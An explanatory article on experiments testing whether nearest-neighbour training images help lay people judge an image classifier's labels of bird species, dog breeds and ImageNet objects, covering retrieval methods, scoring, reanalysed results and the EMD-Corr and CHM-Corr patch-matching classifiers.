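# Nearest-neighbour example explanations in AI-assisted image classification experiments

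## How people are asked to judge an AI's label with similar images

Nearest-neighbour example explanations are photographs from an image classifier's training data, shown beside a new photograph to help a person decide whether the classifier has labelled the new one correctly. A classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as a list of bird species or dog breeds, and its training data are the labelled images it learned from. To test whether the examples help, researchers show people a series of the classifier's labels, some right and some wrong, and count how often people accept and reject them.

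*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical trial. A volunteer sees a photograph of an Elegant Tern, a seabird, which the classifier has labelled a Caspian Tern. Beside it are five photographs of real Caspian Terns, all of which look much like the bird in question. The slides for a talk on the same experiment (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*) reproduce the on-screen text: "Sam guessed the Input image is Caspian Tern with 64% confidence." Sam is the AI's name in the instructions. The volunteer must then answer yes or no to whether the bird is a Caspian Tern.

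The correct answer is no. A birdwatcher might check the bill, which is thick and red in a Caspian Tern and slimmer and more orange in an Elegant Tern. Someone who has never heard of either species has little to go on besides the five photographs. The classifier's second choice, at 31%, was Elegant Tern, but this version of the screen doesn't show this.

In an accept-or-reject task, participants see a photograph that the classifier has labelled, called the query image, and answer yes or no to whether the label is correct. Giang Nguyen and Anh Nguyen, two computer scientists at Auburn University, had already run two such experiments with other co-authors, in 2021 and 2022.

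### Why the experiments use birds and dogs

Telling tern species apart is an example of fine-grained recognition, which means sorting images into narrow classes within one broad class. *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2021) places it between everyday recognition, such as telling a dog from a bird, and identifying a particular individual. Fine-grained recognition is difficult because the classes differ little from each other, while the images within each class differ a great deal. The paper illustrates this with a grid of photographs of four tern species.

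Comparing similar images is hard for a lay person. Two photographs of terns may differ in the spread of the wings, the light and the colour of the bill, and only someone who knows terns can tell which of these differences separates species. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on bird species partly because people who cannot name the bird have to rely on the explanation.

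Most of the bird experiments use CUB-200, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*) collected the photographs from Flickr and had several online workers check each one. Most species have about 60 photographs, and the standard split uses roughly half of them for training. Wah and colleagues warn that some pairs of species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers. Photographs of the same species can show birds flying, swimming or sitting half hidden behind branches. Their 2011 baseline program named the species correctly in 10.3% of uncropped photographs, while the networks in the later experiments reach about 85%.

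Caltech, which hosts CUB-200, warns that some of the dataset's photographs also appear in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes that is often used for a network's initial training. A network may therefore have trained on some of the CUB-200 test images, which could make its accuracy look better than it should. This affects the human experiments less, because the researchers choose how many wrong labels people see.

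Stanford Dogs holds 20,580 photographs of 120 breeds, all drawn from ImageNet, with 100 training images per breed. Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues, in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, explain that the breeds are hard to tell apart because different breeds can look alike and dogs of the same breed can look different. Basset hounds and bloodhounds have similar faces but different colours, while Japanese spaniels and papillons have similar colouring but different faces, so no single feature distinguishes every pair. Within a breed, puppies look unlike adults, and owners clip coats and put clothes on their dogs. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, expected lay participants to find dog labels harder to check than labels for the everyday objects in ImageNet, because they would know far less about breeds.

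### How a system finds similar images

The systems compare images by their feature vectors, lists of numbers that a trained network computes from each image, because comparing pixels would mostly match backgrounds and lighting. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) used ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network with fifty layers. Its last convolutional stage divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid and computes 2,048 numbers for each of the 49 cells. Averaging over the cells gives one list of 2,048 numbers for the whole image.

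To retrieve similar images, the system computes a feature vector for the query image and for every training image, measures the distance from the query's vector to each of the others, and sorts the training images from closest to farthest. The images at the top of the list are the nearest neighbours.

The 2022 experiment measured distance by the angle between two vectors. For vectors a and b, the cosine distance is

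d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1. Suppose each image had only two features, with the query's vector at (3, 4) and a training image's vector at (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, and their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so the cosine distance is 1 − 24/(5 × 5) = 0.04.

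Other experiments, including the tern trial, used the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points. The choice can change which photographs people see, as three invented training images show:

| Training image | Feature vector | Cosine distance from (3, 4) | Straight-line distance from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.04 | 1.41 |
| B | (6, 8) | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| C | (5, 0) | 0.40 | 4.47 |

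By cosine distance B is the nearest neighbour, because its vector has the same proportions as the query's. By straight-line distance B comes last.

On either measure, two images are "near" each other if they are similar in the features that the network learned, which can include the background as well as the animal. In one ImageNet case from the 2022 experiment, a classifier that relied on whole-image neighbours labelled a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, as a parachute. Both the photograph and the parachute pictures showed clouds and blue sky.

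Most displays show only neighbours from the class that the AI predicted, which are called predicted-class examples. If the AI predicts Caspian Tern, for example, the system searches the roughly 30 training photographs of Caspian Terns and shows the five nearest to the query image, even if the bird is another species. A larger pool offers more chances of a close resemblance. The 2021 dog experiment drew its examples from the ImageNet training set, which has about 1,300 images per class on average, and showed only the top three.

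### Examples that follow the decision and examples that make it

The photographs shown with a label may or may not have helped determine it, and the display can look the same either way. The 2021 experiment used post hoc explanations, meaning that a network chose the label from its own class scores and the system looked up the three neighbours afterwards. Different neighbours, or none, would not have changed the label.

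A k-nearest-neighbour classifier chooses its label directly from the neighbours. It finds the k training images closest to the query and outputs the most common class among them. The 2022 experiment used k = 20, which worked best of the four values the researchers tried, and gave the winning class's share of those 20 images as the AI's confidence. On CUB-200, this classifier was almost as accurate as a ResNet-50 with an ordinary output layer, labelling 85.46% of test images correctly against 85.83%.

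The screen showed participants only part of the vote among the 20 nearest neighbours. Suppose that 11 neighbours are Caspian Terns, 7 are Elegant Terns and 2 are Forster's Terns. The label is Caspian Tern, the confidence is 55%, and the screen shows the five nearest Caspian Terns. The seven Elegant Terns are not shown, although they are the best available sign that the label might be wrong. If fewer than five of the 20 neighbours belonged to the winning class, participants saw only those few. A class could win with two votes if the other 18 were spread across many classes, and the screen then showed a confidence of 10%.

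Nguyen and colleagues say an advantage of their 2022 classifiers is that the examples produce the decision, whereas post-hoc examples may misrepresent how a classifier reached its label. That is a good reason to prefer neighbours that vote on the label if one wants to know why the classifier chose a class. It matters less to someone deciding whether a bird is a Caspian Tern, who in both cases sees images of real Caspian Terns that a system picked for their closeness to the query image.

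### Scoring yes and no

Each answer in an accept-or-reject task has one of four outcomes:

| | Participant accepts the label | Participant rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| AI's label is right | Correct acceptance | Wrong rejection |
| AI's label is wrong | Wrong acceptance (over-reliance) | Correct rejection |

The correct acceptance rate is the share of right labels that participants accept, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong labels that they reject. If a participant sees 15 wrong labels and rejects 6, the correct rejection rate is 40%. The other 60% are cases of over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI labels. Participants can reject a label without knowing the right one, so a volunteer can reject "Caspian Tern" without having heard of Elegant Terns.

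Some papers call this yes-or-no judgement the distinction task. Kim and colleagues use that name for a different task, in which participants see four candidate predictions at once, each with its explanation, and pick the correct one. Guessing gives 25% accuracy on their task and 50% on a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of right and wrong labels, so accuracies on the two tasks are not comparable.

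Researchers also have to decide how many wrong labels to include. A classifier that is right 85% of the time would give a participant with 30 trials only four or five errors to catch, too few to measure much. The 2022 experiment therefore used a balanced test set for each classifier, with 300 right and 300 wrong labels. In the 2021 experiment, two in three labels were wrong. For each dataset, it used 150 right labels, 150 ordinary mistakes and 150 mistakes that the researchers had caused by altering the image slightly.

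Overall accuracy on such a set is a poor guide to how a display affects people's decisions. In the invented case below, people who see no examples accept 80% of right labels and reject 40% of wrong ones. Two different displays change these rates. The last column shows accuracy recalculated for ordinary use with a classifier that is right 85% of the time.

| | Correct acceptance rate | Correct rejection rate | Accuracy, half the labels wrong | Accuracy, 15% of labels wrong |
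|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 80% | 40% | 60% | 74% |
| Display A | 90% | 30% | 60% | 81% |
| Display B | 70% | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| Accepting every label | 100% | 0% | 50% | 85% |

On the balanced test set, neither display seems to change overall accuracy. Yet people miss more of the AI's mistakes with display A, while display B helps them catch more but also leads them to reject correct labels. In ordinary use, people are much more accurate with display A, though someone who accepts every label without looking does better than everyone else. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a missed mistake is, so readers need to see the rates of missed mistakes and rejected correct labels separately. Even then, a change like display A's may only mean that people accept labels more readily, with no change in how well they tell right labels from wrong ones.

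### What the examples might do

Showing people examples from the predicted class can plausibly help them spot mistakes. If the label is wrong, even the closest members of that class should lack something that the query image has. A close neighbour may also share the query's pose and viewpoint, which leaves fewer irrelevant differences to distract people. Nguyen and colleagues describe an ImageNet trial from 2021 in which the classifier labelled a bee-eater a lorikeet. The nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters lack, a difference people can notice without expert knowledge of birds.

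Similar images may also seem to confirm a wrong label. A classifier tends to confuse classes that resemble each other, and the retrieval step then selects the images from the wrong class that look most like the query. In the dog trials of 2021, the neighbours often came from a breed almost identical to the true one, such as a mountain dog when the query was a Gordon setter. Nguyen and colleagues call the neighbours in the bird trials "deceivingly similar" to the query image. Other kinds of explanation may have a comparable effect. Kim and colleagues tested heatmaps and matched image parts, and report that participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

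Both arguments can hold, for different images. Much depends on whether people can notice the feature that separates the true class from the predicted one without knowing to look for it. They can with the bee-eater but probably not with the Elegant Tern, so the researcher's choice of dataset considerably affects the result.

In the 2021 and 2022 experiments, even people who saw no neighbours had seen pictures of the predicted class. Before each question, the 2021 experiment showed everyone three training images of the class with a one-sentence definition, and the 2022 experiment showed six photographs of each bird species. Comparing the groups therefore measures what similar photographs add to representative ones.

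Similar images might expose a mismatch between an image and a wrong label, or they might make any label look right. Both possibilities predict that people will accept more of the right labels, so the way to tell them apart is to measure how often people reject the wrong ones, known as the correct rejection rate. If the examples expose mismatches, this rate should be higher than among people who see no neighbours, and if they make any label look right, it should be lower.

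## Dog breeds with three nearest training images

In the 2021 dog experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, showing people similar images made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Random guessing would have rejected about half of the wrong labels on unaltered photographs. People who saw only the AI's confidence score rejected 42%, and people who also saw the three nearest training photographs of the predicted breed rejected 33%.

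The neighbours also led people to accept more of the correct labels, 80% against 75%. The experiment's two main results therefore seem to contradict each other. People were less accurate with neighbours than with a confidence score alone on the full set of test images, but more accurate with neighbours than with any other display on unaltered photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in ordinary use.

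### What each group saw

The classifier was a ResNet-34, a smaller version of the ResNet-50 in the later bird experiment. It had already been trained on all the ImageNet classes, which include dog breeds, so the researchers could use it without retraining. Its confidence score is the probability it assigns to its most likely class.

Every participant saw the query image, the predicted breed and the confidence score. Four of the five groups saw something more:

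| Display | What it adds | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | Nothing | 35 |
| GradCAM | A heatmap of the areas that most raised the predicted breed's score | 30 |
| Extremal Perturbation | A heatmap of the small areas that best support the predicted breed on their own | 31 |
| Salient-object map | A heatmap of the main object, from a separate program that takes no account of the classifier | 32 |
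| Nearest neighbours | Three training photographs of the predicted breed | 31 |

Before each question, everyone saw three sample photographs of the predicted breed. These were picked at random from training images that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 90% confidence, so they probably showed the breed clearly. The neighbour group saw six photographs of the breed in total, including three chosen because they resembled the query image.

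During practice, the neighbour group read that Sam, the AI, had guessed balloon "because the correct label for these three images is balloon". This was inaccurate, since the network had produced its label before the system looked up any neighbours. The wording may have encouraged people to treat the photographs as evidence for the label.

The participants were 159 lay people recruited online, who did not need any knowledge of dogs. Each person used one display throughout. After five practice questions with feedback, they answered 40 questions without feedback. Ten of these were attention checks, five with clearly right labels and five with clearly wrong ones. The researchers kept only people who answered at least eight of the ten correctly, so anyone who accepted every label would have failed. The other 30 answers counted towards the results.

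The researchers collected about two answers for each combination of photograph and display, which is too few to say much about any single photograph but enough to compare groups of them.

### Which images they judged

The researchers first removed 71 photographs of dogs that the classifier had labelled as something other than a dog, because people could reject those labels at a glance. The remaining mistakes all confused one breed with another. The researchers then chose 150 correctly labelled images, 150 ordinary mistakes and 150 altered images.

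The researchers altered images using projected gradient descent. This method calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the error, and repeats, in this case 40 times. The researchers limited the change in each colour value to 16 steps on a scale of 255, so the dog still looked much the same to a person. They kept only images that still fooled the classifier after being saved as JPEG files. Participants saw altered and unaltered images in random order and did not know which were which.

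The researchers sorted the 300 unaltered photographs into six bins of 50, according to the classifier's confidence and whether it was right:

| | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Confidence of 80% or more | Confidence below 30% |
| Medium | Confidence of 40% to 60% | Confidence of 40% to 60% |
| Hard | Confidence below 30% | Confidence of 80% or more |

An image is "easy" here if the confidence score is a good guide to the answer. Someone who accepted confident labels and rejected unconfident ones would get every easy image right and every hard image wrong. The breed in an easy image may still be difficult to tell apart from others.

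### Worse on the full mix, better in ordinary use

The table shows each group's average accuracy on the full mix of images and its estimated accuracy on unaltered photographs in their natural proportions. Nguyen and colleagues give the estimates for confidence scores and neighbours, and the estimates for the three heatmaps follow from their figures for each bin.

| Display | Full mix, two thirds of labels wrong | Unaltered photographs, natural proportions |
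|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 61.71% | 76.45% |
| GradCAM | 60.56% | 79.78% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 56.67% | 76.03% |
| Salient-object map | 61.67% | 75.05% |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.20% | 82.88% |

On the full mix, people shown the nearest training images scored 4.5 points lower than people shown only a confidence score. The researchers report that this difference was statistically significant (p < 0.024) on a Mann–Whitney test, which compares how individual scores rank. The evidence is moderate because scores varied widely within each group. A rough 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 10 points lower to about 1 point higher.

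None of the groups did well on this mix. Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

### Where the 82.88% comes from

To estimate accuracy in ordinary use, the researchers multiplied a group's accuracy in each bin by the share of photographs that fall into that bin naturally, and added up the six results:

accuracy in ordinary use = sum over the six bins of (natural share of the bin × accuracy in the bin)

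The appendix to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* gives the shares and accuracies. The last column below shows how much each bin adds to or subtracts from the neighbour group's lead.

| Bin | Natural share | Confidence only | Neighbours | Effect on the total, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, right label | 70.93% | 86.67% | 97.46% | +7.65 |
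| Medium, right label | 10.45% | 74.07% | 76.92% | +0.30 |
| Hard, right label | 1.12% | 64.41% | 60.42% | −0.04 |
| Easy, wrong label | 3.20% | 66.96% | 56.00% | −0.35 |
| Medium, wrong label | 9.74% | 32.77% | 24.55% | −0.80 |
| Hard, wrong label | 4.56% | 25.86% | 18.75% | −0.32 |
| All | 100% | 76.45% | 82.88% | +6.43 |

The gain comes almost entirely from the first row, which covers photographs the classifier labelled correctly and confidently. People shown only a confidence score rejected 13% of these labels, while people shown neighbours rejected fewer than 3%. These photographs make up a sixth of the unaltered test images but 71% of the reweighted set. People shown neighbours did worse in all three bins of wrong labels.

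Imagine 1,000 labels in ordinary use, of which 825 are right and 175 are wrong. The bin figures imply the following errors:

| | Right labels rejected | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 126 | 110 |
| Neighbours | 47 | 125 |
| Accepting every label | 0 | 175 |

When people see the neighbours, they make 79 fewer needless rejections but miss 15 more mistakes. This is an improvement if the two kinds of error are equally harmful. If a missed mistake is more than about five times as harmful as a needless rejection, people do better with the confidence score alone.

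Nguyen and colleagues also compare these scores with an "AI-only" rule, which accepts a label if the classifier's confidence is at least 50% and rejects it otherwise. The rule scored 81.14%, so the neighbour teams, at 82.88%, appear to be more accurate than the AI alone.

However, the two figures come from different sets of photographs. The researchers scored the rule on all roughly 6,000 dog photographs, but the estimate for people covers only the 4,538 that fit one of the six bins. The bins leave out photographs where the classifier's confidence was 30% to 40% or 60% to 80%, and the classifier is right more often on the rest. Accepting every label scores about 77% on the full set and 82.50% on the binned photographs. The second score is almost as high as that of the neighbour teams.

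On the binned photographs, a simple confidence rule with no person involved is slightly more accurate than people shown nearest neighbours. A rule that accepts labels with a confidence of at least 40% is right on every photograph in three bins (easy correct labels, medium correct labels and easy wrong labels), which together make up 84.58% of the photographs. A cut-off of 60% gives an accuracy of 83.87%.

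### Are people just readier to accept?

Greater readiness to accept labels, which raises scores when most labels are right and lowers them when most are wrong, could explain both results.

On the unaltered dog photographs, half of which were labelled correctly, people shown only a confidence score accepted 66.67% of labels, and people shown neighbours accepted 73.40%. Nguyen and colleagues note that people accepted more labels with every explanation except the salient-object map. They compare this with earlier work on text, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answers whether or not the answers were correct.

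Splitting the rates by whether the label was right gives a better test:

| Labels accepted, unaltered dog photographs | Confidence only | Neighbours | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 75.14% | 79.56% | +4.4 |
| Wrong labels | 58.29% | 66.99% | +8.7 |
| Gap between the two | 16.9 points | 12.6 points | −4.3 |

Acceptance rose more for wrong labels than for right ones, so the gap between the two narrowed. It should have widened if the neighbours had helped people tell right labels from wrong ones.

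The raw gap is an imperfect measure, because a rate already close to 100% has little room to rise. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), allows for this. It converts each acceptance rate into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, and subtracts the position for wrong labels from the position for right labels. A d′ of 0 means a person accepts right and wrong labels equally often. For the unaltered dog photographs, the pooled rates give a d′ of 0.47 with a confidence score alone and 0.39 with neighbours. With roughly 300 answers behind each rate, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

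The bins give a less uniform picture:

| Bin | d′, confidence only | d′, neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.55 | 2.10 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Hard | −0.28 | −0.62 |

The negative values mean that people accepted wrong labels more often than right ones. In the hard bins the classifier is confident when it is wrong and unconfident when it is right, so people who trust the score will make this error. The neighbours may have made it more common. They come from the same network features as the score, so a photograph that the classifier labels with confidence is likely to have close matches in the predicted class, even if the label is wrong. However, each rate in these bins is based on only about 100 answers, and none of the changes in d′ is clearly larger than chance would produce.

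People's greater readiness to accept the AI's labels therefore explains the direction of both results, and there is no good evidence that neighbours improved their judgement of dog breeds overall. But it explains only part of the 6.4-point gain in ordinary use. If 82.5% of labels are right, the pooled acceptance rates give a gain of about 2 points. The rest depends on the large rise in acceptance of confident, correct labels, which could mean that neighbours helped somewhat on the easiest photographs.

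### Why neighbours misled people about altered dogs

Most of the loss on the full mix came from the altered images. If a third of each person's images were altered, the published averages imply that people shown only a confidence score rejected about 68% of the wrong labels on those images, and those shown neighbours rejected about 58%. That 10-point drop would account for roughly three quarters of the overall loss. On the unaltered test photographs, the two groups were close, at 58.33% with only a confidence score and 56.73% with neighbours.

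Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to neighbours from nearly identical breeds. In one case, the classifier labelled an altered photograph of a collie as a Shetland sheepdog, which looks like a small collie. A lay person shown three photographs of Shetland sheepdogs, chosen for their closeness to the query image, would have little reason to reject the label. The same thing happened with ordinary mistakes, such as when the classifier labelled an Eskimo dog as a malamute.

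This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how similar the breeds were. They based it on individual images, selected because people shown only a confidence score had rejected the label and people shown neighbours or heatmaps had not. In one example, the classifier labelled a cocker spaniel as a Bedlington terrier, a breed with a woolly coat and a narrow, lamb-like head. These two breeds look much less alike than a collie and a Shetland sheepdog, so confusingly similar breeds may not be the whole explanation.

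The researchers describe the altered dog photographs as very hard for people to label. Yet with only a confidence score, people caught about 68% of the classifier's mistakes on these photographs, compared with 42% of its ordinary mistakes. A classifier usually confuses two breeds because the dog looks like both, whereas an attack can force a wrong label onto a clear photograph of a typical dog. The three typical photographs of the predicted breed that everyone saw might then be enough to expose the mistake, and neighbours that resemble the query image might make the difference less obvious.

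### Everyday objects gave the opposite result

The researchers ran the same experiment with 161 other people and images from all of ImageNet. Average accuracy on the full mix was 76.08% with neighbours and 72.44% with only a confidence score. The rough 95% interval for that difference runs from just above 0 to about 7 percentage points. People shown neighbours did significantly better than people shown GradCAM or the salient-object map.

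The neighbours helped people judge both right and wrong labels. On unaltered images, people accepted 89.28% of right labels with neighbours and 85.62% without, and they rejected 63.33% of wrong labels with neighbours and 60.80% without. Greater readiness to accept labels can't explain both gains, because it would have led people to reject fewer wrong labels. For these images, d′ rose from 1.34 without neighbours to 1.58 with them. Neighbours also helped with altered images, where people rejected 75.07% of wrong labels, about 4 points more than with a confidence score alone.

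On ImageNet, the classifier often confuses categories that a lay person can tell apart. Neighbours helped people distinguish, for example, an African chameleon from a walking stick (the insect) and a horse cart from a grocery store. When the classifier labelled an altered image of a barracouta (a sea fish) as a tench, people could compare the skin patterns.

The neighbours could also help people accept a correct label that looked doubtful. In one photograph of a partly hidden group of African hunting dogs, people who saw heatmaps wrongly rejected the label, while people who saw the neighbours, which were close-ups of the same animal, accepted it. When the classifier was right but unconfident, people accepted 83.93% of its labels with neighbours and 75.51% without. The neighbours brought no gain for the dog-breed images on which the classifier was right but unconfident.

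On ImageNet, nearest neighbours did not help people distinguish similar classes, such as Cardigan and Pembroke corgis, or palaces and monasteries. On medium-confidence images, people shown neighbours scored 71.11%, compared with 73.63% for people shown only a confidence score. Nguyen and colleagues found that about 63% of the medium-confidence images that neighbour users judged wrongly had debatable dataset labels. In one case, the query image and its nearest neighbour plainly showed the same kind of object, but the dataset gave them different labels. People who accept the AI's label in such a case are counted as wrong even though their judgement is reasonable.

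A short version of the study is titled *Nearest-neighbor is more useful than feature attribution in improving human accuracy*, where "feature attribution" means heatmaps such as GradCAM. This is true for the full ImageNet mix, but on the full dog mix people scored higher with GradCAM than with neighbours. On unaltered ImageNet images in their natural proportions, GradCAM users scored 88.77% and neighbour users about 88.2%, so which display gives higher accuracy depends on the images as well as the dataset.

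The researchers also required ImageNet participants to answer all ten attention checks correctly, but let participants in the dog experiment miss two. This difference in screening may explain part of the large gap in accuracy between the datasets. It is less likely to explain why neighbours helped on only one dataset, since the same standard applied to every display within a dataset.

### Machine-learning experts and people who know the breed

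Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. Five used GradCAM and six used neighbours, and each judged 30 images. The neighbour users averaged 76.67% and the GradCAM users 68.00%.

With so few people, a difference of 9 points is weak evidence, and without a confidence-only group the study can't show whether neighbours helped the experts. The experts who saw neighbours did about as well as lay people with the same display, who averaged 76.08%. Knowing how a system retrieves its neighbours may therefore add little to a person's ability to judge them. These experts judged everyday objects, so their results don't show how dog experts would do.

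The researchers tried to estimate the effect of prior knowledge by asking people before each question whether they knew the class. They conclude that it accounts for about 1 to 6 points of accuracy. The larger effects come from ImageNet, where, with every display, people did better on classes they knew, by up to 6.4 points. With neighbours the difference was 2.1 points.

For dogs, the effect of knowing the breed almost disappears. Neighbour users scored 56.35% on breeds they said they knew and 57.75% on breeds they did not. For users who saw only a confidence score, the two figures were within half a point of each other. About 60% of the neighbour users' dog questions were about a breed they did not know, compared with 18% of the questions in the ImageNet experiment.

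Someone who has met several malamutes may answer yes to "do you know this breed?" without knowing how to tell one from an Eskimo dog, and they need that knowledge to reject a wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that dog experts might do better at the task, and that one can't tell from their study how useful the explanations would be to experts.

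## How a classifier matches patches between two bird photographs

Someone comparing two photographs of terns would probably compare head with head and wing with wing. The systems described so far can't do this, because they average the 49 cells of an image into one feature vector before measuring distance. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Interpretable Deep Metric Learning with Structural Matching* that averaging discards the spatial structure of the image. The distance between two averaged vectors measures how similar the images are overall, but doesn't identify which parts are alike.

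For the 2022 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues built two classifiers that compare individual cells, or patches. They named them EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, where "Corr" is short for correspondence. A patch correspondence is a pair of small regions, one in the query image and one in a training image, that the system has matched as similar. Both classifiers label a photograph in three steps:

1. Find the 50 training images nearest to the query by the cosine distance between whole-image feature vectors.
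2. Re-rank these 50 images by the similarity of five pairs of patches.
3. Output the most common class among the top 20.

Each of the top 20 images has one vote, whatever its position, so the patches affect the label only by determining which 20 of the 50 images vote. Suppose the bird in the earlier example, where Caspian Tern beat Elegant Tern by 11 votes to 7, is really an Elegant Tern. If the patch comparison replaces four of the Caspian Tern images in the top 20 with Elegant Tern images, Elegant Tern wins by 11 votes to 7 and the label is correct.

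Re-ranking can't help if the shortlist contains hardly any Elegant Terns. A longer shortlist would reduce this risk, but Nguyen and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 200 images and found 50 worked best. The shortlist also saves time, since comparing patches with all 5,994 training photographs in CUB-200 would take about 120 times as many comparisons. Phan (2021) had already used a shortlist followed by patch matching in *DeepFace-EMD* to identify faces partly hidden by masks or sunglasses.

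### EMD-Corr: matching as a transport problem

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the least work needed to move several piles of earth into several holes with the same total volume, where work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by how far it travels. In EMD-Corr, the piles are the patches of the query image, the holes are the patches of a training image, and the distance between two patches is the cosine distance between their lists of 2,048 numbers.

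With 49 patches in each image, there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible pairs. Write d_ij for the distance between query patch i and training patch j, and f_ij for the amount that flows from i to j. The problem is to choose the flows that

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ d_ij f_ij

subject to f_ij ≥ 0, Σⱼ f_ij = wᵢ and Σᵢ f_ij = vⱼ

Here wᵢ is the importance weight of query patch i, the size of its pile, and vⱼ is the importance weight of training patch j, the size of its hole. Each set of weights adds up to 1, so the flows also add up to 1. The optimal plan assigns large flows to pairs of important patches that are similar to each other.

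EMD-Corr adapts the method of Zhao and colleagues, which sets each patch's weight by comparing the patch with the average feature vector of the other image. That method sets negative similarities to zero and divides the rest by their total. A patch of query background that resembles nothing in the training image gets a low weight. The weights also help when one photograph shows a whole bird and the other shows only a head, because the parts missing from the second photograph count for less.

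A toy case with two patches per image shows how the flows come out. Suppose the query has a head patch and a sky patch, whose similarities to the training image's average vector are 0.56 and 0.24. Dividing by their total, 0.80, gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The training image has a head patch with weight 0.6 and a water patch with weight 0.4. With the invented distances below, the cheapest plan is:

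| | Training head (weight 0.6) | Training water (weight 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Query head (weight 0.7) | Distance 0.1, flow 0.6 | Distance 0.8, flow 0.1 |
| Query sky (weight 0.3) | Distance 0.9, flow 0 | Distance 0.3, flow 0.3 |

The head-to-head route has the lowest cost, so it carries as much flow as the training head can take, which is 0.6. The remaining 0.1 from the query's head and all 0.3 from the sky have to go to the water patch. The total cost is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.23. Moving 0.1 of the flow away from the head-to-head route would add 0.13 to the cost.

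For the full 49-by-49 problem, EMD-Corr uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which finds an approximate solution quickly. It starts with a table of patch pairs, with larger entries for more similar patches. It scales each row to sum to the weight of its query patch, then scales each column to sum to the weight of its training patch. Scaling the columns changes the row sums, so EMD-Corr repeats both steps 100 times.

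EMD-Corr then keeps only the five patch pairs with the largest flows, multiplies each pair's distance by its flow, and adds up the results. The training images with the lowest sums rank highest. Zhao and colleagues had added up all the pairs and combined the result with the whole-image distance. Nguyen and colleagues did neither, so that people could see exactly which patches had determined the ranking. In preliminary tests, they found that 9 or more pairs made the display too crowded and that 3 pairs gave people too little information.

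Keeping only the largest flows can rank a training image ahead of one that matches better overall. If EMD-Corr keeps just one flow in the toy case, the first training image scores 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Suppose a second training image has an equally good head match but a worse background match, at a distance of 0.5, and that the head patches in both images of this new comparison have a weight of 0.55. Over all pairs, the second image is further away, at 0.28 against 0.23 for the first. On the largest flow alone, it scores 0.055 and ranks ahead of the first, because less of the total flow passes between the heads.

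Using only five patch pairs instead of all 2,401 seems to have little effect on accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues report that EMD-Corr labels 84.98% of CUB-200 test photographs correctly with five pairs and 85.42% with all of them. On ImageNet, five pairs are slightly better, at 74.93% against 74.59%.

The importance weights make a larger difference to bird labels. When every patch had the same weight, accuracy on CUB-200 fell to 79.72%. Some of that drop may come from the five-pair rule. With equal weights, no flow can exceed 1/49, so many flows may be almost tied for largest, which would make the choice of five nearly arbitrary. A test with equal weights and all 2,401 pairs would separate the two effects, but the researchers don't report one.

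### CHM-Corr: finding the counterparts first

EMD-Corr measures the similarity of every pair of patches and uses those measurements to match the patches. CHM-Corr first finds one counterpart in the training image for each of the 49 query patches, then measures how similar the matched patches are.

The classifier finds the counterparts with a separate network, described in *Convolutional Hough Matching Networks* (Min and Cho, 2021). This network considers many candidate matches and checks whether they imply the same change in the object's position and size between the two images. For instance, if a bird's head is further left in the training photograph, its breast should usually be further left too, so matches that imply the same shift support each other. Nguyen and colleagues tried two other matching networks and found this one the fastest and most accurate in their classifier.

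CHM-Corr scores each of the 50 shortlisted images as follows:

1. Place a point at the centre of each of the 49 query patches and let the matching network find the corresponding point in the training image. The patch containing that point is the counterpart.
2. Compare each query patch with the training image's average feature vector. This gives a 7-by-7 similarity map.
3. Keep the query patches that score at least 0.55 on the map and discard the others.
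4. Compute the cosine similarity between each remaining patch and its counterpart, and add up the five highest values.

The demo code in *added CHM classification* rescales the map before applying the threshold, so that the lowest patch scores 0 and the highest scores 1. A score of 0.55 is therefore relative to the other patches in the same photograph. The exact threshold had little effect on accuracy, which stayed between 73.78% and 74.52% when Nguyen and colleagues tried eight values from 0.2 to 0.8 on 5,000 ImageNet images.

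CHM-Corr treats importance more crudely than EMD-Corr, since each patch counts either fully or not at all. It also lets any number of query patches match the same training patch, such as one showing a beak, whereas EMD-Corr limits the flow a training patch can receive to its weight.

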